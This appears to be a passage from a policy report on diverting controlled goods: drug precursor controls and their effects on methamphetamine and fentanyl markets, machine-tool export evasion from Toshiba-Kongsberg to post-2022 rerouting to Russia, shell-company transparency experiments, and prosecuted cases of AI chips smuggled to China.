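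The rules on ephedrine tablets took full effect in August 1995, the same year as the closures. Over the 18 months ending that year, DEA and foreign officials also blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of ephedrine on its way to traffickers, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. Two earlier studies by Cunningham and Liu credited the August rules with falls in California, one with a 48% fall in hospital admissions and the other with a 51% fall in arrests. Dobkin and Nicosia attribute almost exactly the same falls to the closures, and the two explanations can't both be entirely right. The episode is good evidence that cutting off precursors can disrupt a drug market, but weaker evidence that closing companies does more than regulating them.

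### What a short shock is worth

Six years before Dobkin and Nicosia published their paper, the American drug-policy researchers Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins questioned how much to read into such episodes. In *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (2003), a response to Cunningham and Liu's study of hospital admissions, they asked whether other indicators had moved as they would in a real shortage.

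The results for 1995 were mixed. Emergency department reports of methamphetamine fell by 31% nationally in the following year, while reports of other drugs rose by 6%. In San Diego, the share of arrested men who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. But deaths involving the drug in six cities fell by only 4%, and the national price series showed no increase. Dobkin and Nicosia later found that the price had tripled. These price findings conflict unless the rise was largely regional, because even a four-month spike should appear in quarterly figures.

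The falls after the 1989 law are harder to interpret because reports of other drugs dropped by 25% at about the same time, when the Colombian and American governments were cracking down on the cocaine trade. Something broader than precursor control probably contributed to the falls.

Reuter and Caulkins also objected to judging a control by its largest effect, because a short, deep fall may prevent less harm than a long, shallow one. As a rough illustration, suppose hospital admissions drop by half at once and then recover in a straight line over 18 months. The average drop over that period is 25%, so the total avoided equals four and a half months of normal admissions. That is worthwhile, but much less than "admissions fell by half" suggests, and the rule may burden sellers and patients for as long as it lasts. By this reasoning, closures look better than permanent restrictions, because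 shutting down a criminal supplier places little burden on anyone else.

### From California to Mexico

Displacement to another place can also happen within a country. In January 1993 California began requiring a licence to sell hydriodic acid, another regulated chemical, and the price there rose by as much as 500%. In late March, the president of a Californian chemical company opened a new company in Sparks, Nevada, which sold 800 pounds of the acid within three days. DEA watched customers drive over from California, buy only the acid and drive back. Some paid Nevada residents to buy it for them.

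Methamphetamine production shifted to Mexico on a far larger scale. In a 2023 study that Giommoni and colleagues summarise, Freylejer and Orr estimated that precursor controls raised American producers' costs by 114% to 190%, which on its own could have more than doubled the drug's price. But imports rose from about 60% of supply to between 75% and 85% in the areas nearest the Mexican border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the farthest areas. This cancelled 62% to 83% of the price rise that the controls would have caused. Freylejer and Orr still found some increase in price, whereas Dobkin and colleagues found none after the state restrictions of 2004 to 2006.

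In 2005, Mexico began limiting pseudoephedrine imports to what lawful manufacturers needed. In 2007, the authorities moved against Unimed Pharm Chem, which they accused of importing the chemical illegally, and seized more than $200 million in cash. Methamphetamine treatment admissions fell by 56% in Mexico, and voluntary admissions fell by 48% in Texas. The share of Americans who reported using the drug in the past year fell by 35%, and the effect had not fully worn off when the data ended in 2014. Mexico introduced a general ban on the precursors in 2008, but it had no detectable effect in the United States.

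Timing may explain part of the contrast between the closure and the ban. By 2008 the largest known diverter was already gone, and other producers had had several years' warning to change suppliers or methods. Methamphetamine producers can also keep switching to unlisted ingredients, so a list of banned chemicals works poorly against them. According to Giommoni and colleagues, regulators now face "pre-precursors", from which traffickers make the controlled precursors, and "designer precursors", which chemists create to fall outside the legal lists.

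### What 37 interventions have in common

Giommoni and colleagues collected every study they could find that measured the effect of a precursor control and met minimum design standards. They kept 26 studies, published between 2003 and 2023, from 11,289 search results. Twenty came from the United States, and 23 concerned methamphetamine. The studies covered 37 interventions, of which the reviewers judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective.

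| Target | Interventions | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| Closure of a diverting company | 2 | 2 |

The retail figure makes the controls look more effective than they were. In North America, the successes mostly meant that police found fewer laboratories, and the reviewers report no wider effect there on price or purity. The two closures, the American one in 1995 and the Mexican one in 2007, are too few to establish a success rate. The review also counts the American tablet rules of August 1995 as a separate success, so two of the 14 may describe largely the same fall in supply.

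In the reviewers' view, the successful interventions removed an ingredient that producers critically needed, either by restricting access to it or by shutting down a company that diverted it. The failures concerned chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small operations, or left another source within reach. For example, the 1989 law covered pure acetic anhydride, which heroin producers used, and heroin prices rose by 93%. A 2005 rule extended controls to mixtures containing the chemical, which few producers were using, and nothing measurable happened. (It may still have closed off a fallback. A rule that blocks a route before anyone takes it will look like a failure in this kind of study.)

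This explanation is close to circular, because the clearest sign that an ingredient was critical is that its disappearance disrupted the market. To use the finding in advance, a regulator would need to know which chemicals large producers depend on, who supplies them and what the alternatives are. The review helps with the last question. Disruptions to methamphetamine markets typically lasted between four months and two years. The 1989 law disrupted heroin markets for two to five years and cocaine markets for one to two, and a 2006 rule on sodium permanganate, a chemical used in cocaine production, seems to have had effects for at least seven years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that heroin and cocaine producers have fewer substitute chemicals and can't relocate as easily as methamphetamine producers.

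The cocaine result is also the most surprising in the review. After the 2006 rule, the US price of cocaine doubled and the share of people who reported using it in the past year fell by 32%. If a rule in one country could disrupt South American production that much, other countries that import the same cocaine should have had a shortage too. The reviewers call for tests of this. Much of the evidence comes from James Cunningham's team. Giommoni had separately examined twelve of the team's studies and found that the team sometimes assumed too readily when a law would start to have an effect and neglected other explanations for sudden changes in the market.

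None of the 26 studies examines how strictly officials enforced the rules, so it is unclear whether a well-designed law is enough or whether the successful laws had more inspectors enforcing them.

### New suppliers for Czech producers

The Czech Republic is a useful comparison because small "kitchen" producers dominated its long-established methamphetamine market. It had 264 of the 300 illegal methamphetamine laboratories that the European Union recorded in 2017. Until 2009 producers usually bought pseudoephedrine medicines in local pharmacies. The government then tightened the rules on these sales in stages, and producers turned to neighbouring countries.

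*The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) looked for changes in monthly arrests and hospital cases from 2004 to 2016. Because the rules had come in gradually, the study used a statistical test to find when the averages shifted instead of choosing a date in advance. Methamphetamine arrests averaged about 112 a month from 2006 until early 2013, with no shift around 2009, and then rose to 158. Hospital cases of non-fatal poisoning did not shift until late 2013, when they doubled from 2.2 to 4.4 a month. Police had made drug markets a priority that year, which probably explains much of the rise in arrests.

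Arrests of foreign nationals did rise when the rules changed, from an average of 3.3 a month until mid-2009 to 7.8 until the start of 2013 and 14.9 afterwards. Petruželka and Barták conclude that regulation moved the market towards foreign and more organised suppliers without shrinking it.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Police data for 2009 were missing, so the researchers estimated the figures for that year, which is when foreign arrests appear to jump. Foreign nationals also remained under a tenth of those arrested. If organised groups were taking over, arrests for organised drug crime should have risen, but they fell from 28 a month in 2008 and 2009 to about 4 from 2010 to 2013, before recovering to 9. The researchers think producers had stepped up their activity before the rules came in, which could explain the early peak. Official reports support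 the shift to foreign sources and larger laboratories, but the arrest figures alone would not establish it. The study also had no usable data on price or purity, so it could have missed a temporary shortage.

### Fentanyl precursors and falling deaths

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, is the leading cause of fatal overdoses in the United States. Its supply has shifted between countries at least once. A Chinese ban on fentanyl production in 2018 created an opportunity for producers in Mexico, according to *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026). Controls then had to cover the chemicals used to make fentanyl as well as the drug itself. Since 2017, governments have added several of these precursors to the lists under the 1988 UN convention. Fortune (2026) reports signs that China, at Washington's urging, acted in 2023 against companies selling chemicals for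 drug production, though outsiders know little about what it did.

Overdose deaths began to fall that same year. They dropped 40%, from 112,418 in the 12 months to August 2023 to an estimated 66,937 in the 12 months to April 2026. Most of the decline was in deaths involving fentanyl.

Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues argue in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026) that a major disruption in the fentanyl trade contributed to the fall in overdose deaths. They combined American and Canadian government data with Reddit posts, in which more US users complained of a fentanyl "drought" in 2023. Reddit users are not a representative sample, but they described a shortage before researchers had a theory about one. The drug became both weaker and harder to find, according to Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026). Deaths also fell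 in Canada, which a change in American health policy would not explain.

Reuter and Caulkins, the sceptics of 2003, helped write the paper. Caulkins still has general doubts about seizing drugs. Traffickers who lose a shipment "can usually just replace it", he said in an Inter-American Dialogue article (2026). A shortage of precursors may be more damaging because it can affect many shipments at once.

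The evidence for a shortage is stronger than the evidence that China caused it. The paper says only that the disruption was "possibly tied" to Chinese government actions, and Reuter told reporters, "we thought we could make a case". Singer accepts that a supply shock may have contributed to the decline in overdoses, but thinks the paper gives too much weight to Chinese controls and too little to traffickers' ability to adapt (*The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations*, 2026).

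Other researchers and campaigners emphasise changes among users. Drug Policy Alliance's *What's Reducing Overdose Deaths?* (2026) gives part of the credit to naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, and to treatment with methadone and buprenorphine, but accepts that the drug supply also changed. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, judge the changes in naloxone and buprenorphine use too small to explain the fall. Reuter also co-wrote the supply-shock paper, so the two are not independent evidence for the same view. American Council on Science and Health's *Why Overdose Deaths Are Falling* points to users switching from injecting fentanyl to smoking it, which may carry a lower risk of overdose. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions the possibility that many of the people at highest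 risk had already died.

The timing across states is hard to reconcile with a single cause. By Dasgupta's count, deaths peaked in eight states in 2020, in 17 in 2021 and in another 20 before mid-2023. A shock in 2023 can't have started the decline in those 45 states, but it could have accelerated it. In all four regions of the country, deaths fell fastest in 2024. The pandemic may also have raised the earlier peak. Dasgupta cites an estimate that factors related to COVID could account for up to 49% of the increase in deaths in 2020, and some of that increase might have reversed without any change in supply.

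If a shortage was the main cause, it has lasted longer than most of the methamphetamine disruptions. Stobbe's *U.S. overdose deaths fell again in 2025* (2026) reports that deaths fell by about 14% that year. Reuter and his colleagues suspect that a recent slowdown in the decline means producers have found other sources of precursors. If fentanyl's purity recovered and deaths rose with it, the case for a supply shock would be stronger. If deaths stayed low, changes among users would look more important. New contaminants could confuse that test, because a more toxic mixture could raise deaths even if fentanyl stayed scarce. OPB's *Historic decline in U.S. overdose deaths threatened by changing street drug supply* (2026) reports official warnings about the spread of two such contaminants, medetomidine and cychlorphine.

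## Front companies and false end users: machine tools

A large machine tool can cost several million dollars, so sales are few and a government can examine each export, whereas precursor controls have to cover thousands of small sales by shops and chemical dealers. A forbidden buyer of a machine tool therefore needs a convincing story about who is buying it or what it is for.

### Companies in place of people

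A shell company is a registered firm with little or no business of its own. Zimmerman points out in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that it can still hold a bank account, own property and go to court. Many shells are lawful, but they are useful for diversion because they can hide the beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately owns or controls the company.

A front company poses as the real user of the goods. Some are shells, but a working factory can also be a front if it orders two machines and passes one on.

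An end-user statement declares who will use the goods and for what purpose, and usually includes a promise not to re-export them. A front company normally has to sign a false one, but the seller and the real buyer can also agree on a false statement without using a front.

Front companies are easier to replace than straw buyers at a gun shop. A straw buyer has one name and one clean record, and she may go to prison for using them to buy a gun for somebody else. An organiser can register a new company, use it for a few orders and abandon it when a supplier becomes suspicious. Checking the new company's name against a list of banned firms will find nothing, because the company didn't exist when officials wrote the list.

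### Why governments control machine tools

A machine tool's capability depends partly on how many axes it can control at once. An axis is a direction in which the tool or the workpiece can move or turn. Two axes are enough to cut a flat outline, but the surface of a propeller blade curves and twists, so a machine needs several axes moving together to cut it accurately. A computer coordinates these movements, a method called computer numerical control (CNC). The same machine can cut propellers for both ferries and submarines.

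During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee in Paris called CoCom. In the early 1980s, its rules allowed sales of machine tools that controlled two axes at once, but anything more capable needed special permission. CoCom had no treaty basis and could not punish anyone. Each member country licensed and policed its own exporters. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes a permanent CoCom staff of about a dozen with a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

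CoCom members also had a procedure for confirming where goods went. The importer's government certified that the buyer would receive the goods and not re-export them without permission, and it later verified delivery. The procedure relies on the importing government wanting to prevent diversion, so it is of little use when that government is the forbidden buyer.

### Propeller mills for Leningrad

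Around 1980, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB sought machines that could cut very large propellers. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. The Soviet organisation also wanted computer controllers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker. According to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken, 1988), a Norwegian study of the affair, the organisation insisted on equipment of a quality that neither company was allowed to sell it.

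The table compares the equipment with its description in the export papers, using details from King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) and from Wicken.

| Contract | Equipment supplied | Description in the export papers |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine, 1981 | Four nine-axis propeller mills, $17.4 million | A two-axis model, for a civilian electricity project |
| Kongsberg, 1981 | Controllers and software for nine axes, about $2 million | A two-axis version, for a civilian site |
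| Toshiba Machine, 1983 | Four five-axis propeller mills, $10.7 million | Drilling machines |

The mills from the first contract stood two storeys high and could shape propellers up to about ten metres across. They went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad.

Wrubel notes that earlier diversions had typically gone through third countries, but these exporters named Leningrad as the destination on the forms and lied about the machines and their use. They also exported through a respectable company with a long record, which can reassure officials better than a new front company. Wako Koeki had attracted export officials' attention by trading with Vietnam, so C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses and Toshiba Machine's usual broker, handled the export instead. Toshiba Machine later admitted using C. Itoh to avoid suspicion.

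The Japanese trade ministry's inspectors did not question the application, and nobody noticed that the machines at the dock were a different model from the one on the permit. Wicken explains that customs officers in Japan and Norway weren't equipped to inspect such goods, so they relied on the exporters' paperwork and honesty. Engineers from both countries then travelled to the Soviet Union six times over 18 months to install the mills.

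### A letter from Moscow

In the most detailed account of how the sale came to light, Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow, Hitori Kumagai, lost his job and allegedly threatened to reveal the deal unless someone paid him to keep quiet. Nobody paid him, and in December 1985 he wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they worked it out from a series of clues, and both accounts could be true.

Little happened for more than a year. American officials pressed Japan to investigate and told Norway about the case in January 1987. Norway's trade ministry reviewed Kongsberg's export applications and found no sign of a violation, but Kongsberg had written the applications itself, so they were unlikely to reveal one. Police confirmed the allegation only after searching the company's files and questioning witnesses. They found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the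 Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987. Most could steer three axes, one more than the rules allowed, but three orders were for systems that could steer five or nine.

An insider's letter about one sale led police to 13 years of illegal exports that licensing officials had missed. According to Wicken, Kongsberg's staff took part partly because their division was close to bankruptcy and because many European engineers saw the CoCom rules as a way of protecting American industry. A rule that depends on exporters describing their own goods honestly is weak if they don't think it is legitimate.

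### Damage and punishment

American politicians claimed that the mills had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its former level. One Pentagon official put the cost of catching up at $25 billion to $30 billion. King's College London reports estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to be very useful.

Wicken is more sceptical, though he had to rely on public sources for a secret subject. Soviet designers seem to have already known what shape a quiet propeller needed, and skilled workers could finish one by hand, as American yards still largely did. The new mills mainly let the Soviet navy make good propellers faster. On nuclear submarines, the machinery was also probably louder than the propellers. American officials gave conflicting statements about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba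 Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

In March 1988, a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two of its executives suspended prison sentences. Prosecutors could not charge them with selling the mills because Japan's three-year time limit had run out, so the convictions were for supplying parts and software afterwards.

Toshiba Machine's fine was less than 0.1% of the value of the first contract. A ban on its exports to communist countries cost it an estimated $100 million or more, over three times its revenue from both contracts. If a fifth of that revenue was profit (an invented figure), a 6% chance of such a ban would have been enough to make the sales unprofitable on average. The company's managers presumably thought the chance was lower or didn't expect so severe a penalty.

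Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and extended the time limit for prosecution to five years. Its trade ministry planned to increase its CoCom inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and proposed random checks inside companies and extending its own time limit from two years to ten.

A 1988 U.S. law required the president to penalize any foreign company that broke CoCom-based controls in a way that substantially strengthened Soviet forces in certain critical technologies. The president had to bar the company's products from the United States for two to five years and stop the government from buying from it. The same penalties applied to its parent company, but the parent was exempt if it had not knowingly broken the rules and its own government ran an effective control system. This exemption gave large companies a reason to lobby for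 better enforcement at home.

### Russia's routes through third countries

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned exports to Russia of a wide range of advanced technology and industrial goods. Exporters evading the ban could no longer list a Russian city on the form and claim a harmless use, as Toshiba Machine had done, so they had to name another country instead.

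Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic were convenient places to reroute goods because they share a customs union with Russia, which lets goods cross into Russia with minimal checks. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development economists Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), looks for this rerouting in customs data. It covers monthly EU and UK exports from 2017 to 2023, divided into more than 5,000 product groups.

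A simple rise in exports to Armenia would prove little, because Armenia might be booming. The researchers therefore made three comparisons at once: before and after sanctions, sanctioned and ordinary goods, and the suspect destinations and the rest of the world. For example, suppose European exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia rise from 100 to 210 while exports of ordinary goods rise from 100 to 150. Sanctioned goods have then grown 40% more than ordinary ones (210 ÷ 150 = 1.4). If there is no such gap in exports to other countries, that 40% is the abnormal growth. The equation does this for every product and month:

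ln(exports) = β × (after sanctions × sanctioned product × suspect destination) + product–destination effect + product–month effect + destination–month effect + error

As in Siegel's equation for gun permits, the effects account for lasting differences and general swings, which here include booms and slumps in each country. The coefficient β measures what remains after these are removed.

Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries grew about 25% to 45% more than exports of other goods, depending on the type of good. The gap opened in April 2022 and widened over the summer, so traders needed only weeks to start using the new routes. The three countries' recorded exports of sanctioned goods to Russia also roughly tripled relative to their exports of other goods there.

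Some of this growth may be innocent. A Kazakh factory that used to buy German machines from a distributor in Moscow might have started ordering them from Germany, and those orders could show up as rerouting in the equation's results. The researchers also compared what European countries recorded as exports to the three countries with what those countries recorded as imports. The two figures matched fairly well from 2017 to 2021, but in 2022 and again in 2023, more than $2 billion of goods recorded as exports never showed up as imports. Direct orders from Kazakh factories can't explain this gap, because those machines would have reached Kazakhstan and been recorded there.

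Much of this freight travels overland through Russia, and the missing goods most likely stopped there. They made up about half of the abnormal exports. This form of transshipment is simple because the goods don't have to reach the country on the papers. A similar comparison raised suspicions of chip smuggling through Malaysia, but ordinary differences in record-keeping are a less likely cause here because the change in 2022 was sudden.

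In February 2023 the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia. Missing trade in those goods then fell somewhat relative to other goods but did not disappear. Rerouting was less common for products whose sellers usually depend on bank finance, perhaps because banks also check the paperwork.

The extra exports to the three countries replaced only about 10% of the fall in direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), a later version of the study, puts the offset at under 10% overall but over 50% for many individual products. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether an arms factory could get a particular component. The estimates also leave out Western-brand goods shipped from outside the EU and UK, such as a German machine already in a Chinese warehouse.

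The rerouting continues. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia’s Wartime Trade* describes a report that found that flows of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025. The list of high-priority goods includes automated machine tools.

### Paying more for the same machine

Russian buyers also turned to China and Turkey, which had not imposed sanctions. Most of that trade is displacement rather than diversion, since a Chinese manufacturer selling its own product to Russia may not be breaking any law at home. Russia's supply still fell. Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) estimate that imports of the goods that sanctioning countries had banned dropped by 60%, while total imports of those products from all countries dropped by 31%. Output at Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports fell by 14%, according to *Trade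 sanctions*, a Bank of Finland paper.

Sanctioned goods that still reached Russia cost more. Korhonen and Simola (2025) found in *From sanctions to price surges* that the prices of these goods had risen, often drastically, even when they came from countries that had not imposed sanctions. Export-controlled goods from China became 87% more expensive for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sent elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026). RBC-Ukraine reported that Turkish prices for sanctioned goods rose by 25% to 55%.

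A price rise like this works as a tax on the forbidden buyer, except that the middlemen and foreign manufacturers keep the money. Suppose a Russian factory's budget bought 100 machines in 2021. After an 87% rise, the same budget buys 53, while a factory in another country facing the 9% rise can still buy 92. But if the Russian factory makes missiles, the government will probably increase the factory's budget by 87% so it can still buy all 100. The control then stops no machines, but it uses up money the government could have spent on something else.

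Diverters earn this same mark-up, so higher prices are evidence both that the control is working and that people have a strong reason to break it. More pressure on the traders can help. *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, another Bank of Finland publication, describes a "cat-and-mouse game" in which new restrictions led to new workarounds, but its model suggests that penalties on firms in third countries make re-exporting less attractive.

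The price figures may overstate price rises. Researchers usually calculate prices by dividing the customs value of a shipment by its quantity or weight, so a shift towards better machines looks like a price rise. Importers may also overstate prices to move money out of Russia. Comparing prices in Russia with prices elsewhere corrects for worldwide inflation but not for either of these distortions.

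### Spare parts, unlock codes and used machines

A buyer who gets a machine past the controls still needs parts, software and repairs, perhaps for decades. The Soviet shipyard had a five-year service agreement. This dependence gives the maker some control after the sale, if it checks whom it is serving.

Haas Automation, a Californian maker of CNC machines, did not check its end users carefully enough. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $1,044,781 to settle 21 apparent violations of US sanctions on Russia, according to OFAC (2025), the Treasury office that enforces them. Between December 2019 and March 2022, Haas had indirectly supplied sanctioned Russian entities with one machine, 13 orders of spare parts and seven authorisation codes for machines they owned. The eight end users had ties to Russia's arms and defence sector, and the codes could have let them use machines that would otherwise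 have stayed locked.

In a parallel settlement with BIS (2025), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, Haas admitted 41 violations involving listed companies in China and Russia. The parts were worth about $29,254 in total but were used to service machines worth far more. According to BIS, Haas sold the parts to its authorised distributors, who did the servicing. Haas therefore knew its immediate customers well, and they were real businesses doing what they claimed to do, but nobody at Haas had adequately checked who owned the machines.

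The case shows that regulators will penalise a company over small parts and a numeric code, which should encourage other makers to ask who a distributor wants a code for. Most of the Russian dealings predate the 2022 invasion, so the case doesn't show how a maker behaved under the later, much broader bans.

Used machines are harder to track than new ones. A factory that bought a machine lawfully in 2010 can sell it to a dealer, who can sell it to a trader in another country, and the maker may learn of the sales only when someone asks for a repair. Trade data are little help, because studies like that of Chupilkin and colleagues use six-digit customs codes, which don't separate used machine tools from new ones. Some makers fit devices that lock a machine when someone moves it, so the new owner has to contact them.

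### Asking for an anonymous company by email

If every company had to reveal its real owner, a front would be much riskier to run. International standards already require the firms that set up companies to identify their clients. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether these firms comply by posing as customers who wanted to stay anonymous.

The report *Global Shell Games* draws on more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 providers in 182 countries. The researchers used 21 fictitious identities, Sharman explains in a 2014 piece of the same name on the Global Anticorruption Blog. Some looked harmless, while others had the profile of a corrupt official or someone financing terrorism. The team randomly assigned the versions of the email, so differences in the replies should reflect the email's content and not which firm received it. They counted a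 provider as compliant if it asked for proper proof of identity.

Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any. Someone who wanted an untraceable company could therefore expect to find one after a few emails.

*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) found that offering to pay extra made providers less likely to comply. Signs of corruption deterred some providers from replying, but also made providers less likely to ask for proper identification. Mentioning international law had no significant effect overall.

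*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) found that providers in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, were significantly less compliant than those in developing countries or tax havens. Providers in tax havens complied the most, and references to international law did affect their behaviour. One plausible reason is that rich countries had spent years pressing tax havens to enforce the standards while doing less about their own providers. A customer's registration in a respectable country therefore gives an exporter only weak evidence that anyone has checked who owns the company.

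The experiment measured replies to emails, and the researchers did not complete the purchases. Some providers that asked for nothing might have demanded a passport before finishing the paperwork. Others that never replied may have been refusing, or may have taken the message for spam. The real rate of compliance could therefore be somewhat higher than measured, but a diverter needs only one willing provider.

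### Ownership reports in the United States

The United States tried to close this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all domestic companies. That left only about 20,000 foreign companies under the rule, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

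A final rule made the exemption permanent from August 14, 2026. FinCEN will also delete the information that Americans had already filed, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The reporting duty now covers only companies formed abroad that have registered to do business in a US state and don't qualify for another exemption, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Permanently Lifts Certain Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). These companies don't have to report American owners.

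A front company registered in Florida, like the one in the Tampa chip case, therefore has no duty to tell FinCEN who owns it. The old rule would mainly have helped investigators, who could have searched for other companies with the same owner once they suspected one. Chip and machine-tool sellers could not have looked up the owner, because the database was never open to ordinary businesses. A diverter could have filed a false name, but prosecutors could have charged that as another crime, much like the false answer on a gun buyer's form.

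## How AI chips have reached China

AI chip smugglers have used front companies, false end-user statements and transshipment, much as machine-tool exporters did. The rules they evade date from October 2022, when the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China. The requirement applies to mainland China and Hong Kong, and covers re-exports from third countries. Commerce tightened the rules in October 2023, and in April 2025 extended them to the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It lifted that restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports itself, as Epoch AI recounts. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would also allow H200 sales to China, and in January 2026 Commerce began considering licence applications for them case by case. Sales inside the United States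 and to many other countries need no licence, so a diverter mainly needs a plausible customer in one of those places.

Most of what is known about the routes comes from criminal cases, and much of it is still allegation. An indictment sets out what prosecutors believe they can prove, and even a guilty plea settles only the defendant's own part. The table separates allegations from guilty pleas for the main American cases.

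| Case | Scale | Pleaded guilty | Charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips, including attempts | Alan Hao Hsu and his company, October 2025 | |
| Relabelled chips | Not stated separately | | Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, late 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | | Four people, November 2025 |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them diverted | Ting-Wei Sun, October 2026 | Yih-Shyan Liaw (pleaded not guilty), Ruei-Tsang Chang and Shuwei Shao (both at large) |

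### Relabelled chips in American warehouses

Hsu's case was part of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation the Justice Department announced in December 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. The government seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

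The $160 million is probably much more than the value of the 1,776 H100s that Epoch AI counts as having reached China. Epoch AI's figures for two other cases imply a price of about $25,000 a chip, which would make the 1,776 H100s worth roughly $44 million. The comparison is rough because Hsu also dealt in H200s, but it suggests that most of the $160 million may have been for failed export attempts.

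In the charges against Gong and Yuan, prosecutors allege that Gong's co-conspirators got chips through straw buyers and intermediaries, who claimed that the customers were in the United States or in countries to which the chips could be exported without a licence. The chips went to several American warehouses, where workers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the goods for export as generic computer parts.

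The straw buyer deceives only the seller, and a customs officer may still open the box. Smugglers use a false label and a vague description on the export papers to get the chips past that officer.

The smugglers also had to check the chips they received. According to prosecutors, Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled chips on behalf of a Hong Kong logistics company. He allegedly agreed that the inspectors should be told not to mention China. When federal agents detained some equipment, he allegedly discussed what story might get it released. A gun trafficker can operate with one straw buyer and a car, but this scheme allegedly needed buyers, warehouse workers, inspectors and a freight company, any of whom could have talked to investigators.

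### Servers for a company that couldn't use them

The largest case involves Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. It isn't a defendant, and prosecutors don't name it, but news organisations have identified it. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the original March 2026 charges against Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

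Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian firm that prosecutors call Company-1 to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly sent Super Micro false documents showing Company-1 as the end user.

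Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The only specific figure for diverted goods in the March announcement is at least $510 million, for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, although news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. Epoch AI quotes a passage from the indictment alleging that "most" of the servers ended up in China, and so assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth did. The few weeks of heavy shipments came just after Washington restricted the H20, which gave Chinese buyers a new reason to look for other chips, though the timing may be a coincidence.

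Prosecutors also allege that Company-1 had nowhere to store or use so many servers. A seller could have checked this by asking which data centre the servers were going to and whether it had enough room and power for them, without knowing who owned the company or what its executives intended. A similar check wouldn't help a gun dealer spot a straw buyer, because a pistol takes up so little space that any buyer could store one.

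In this case, though, two of the people accused of deceiving Super Micro worked there. Liaw was its senior vice-president for business development and would likely have known what its compliance staff would ask. Similarly, in ATF's gun investigations, corrupt dealers were rare, but cases involving them averaged far more guns than cases involving straw buyers.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea makes it hard to deny there was a scheme, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew. Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, and is awaiting trial. Super Micro has cut ties with all three men.

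### Replicas for the inspectors

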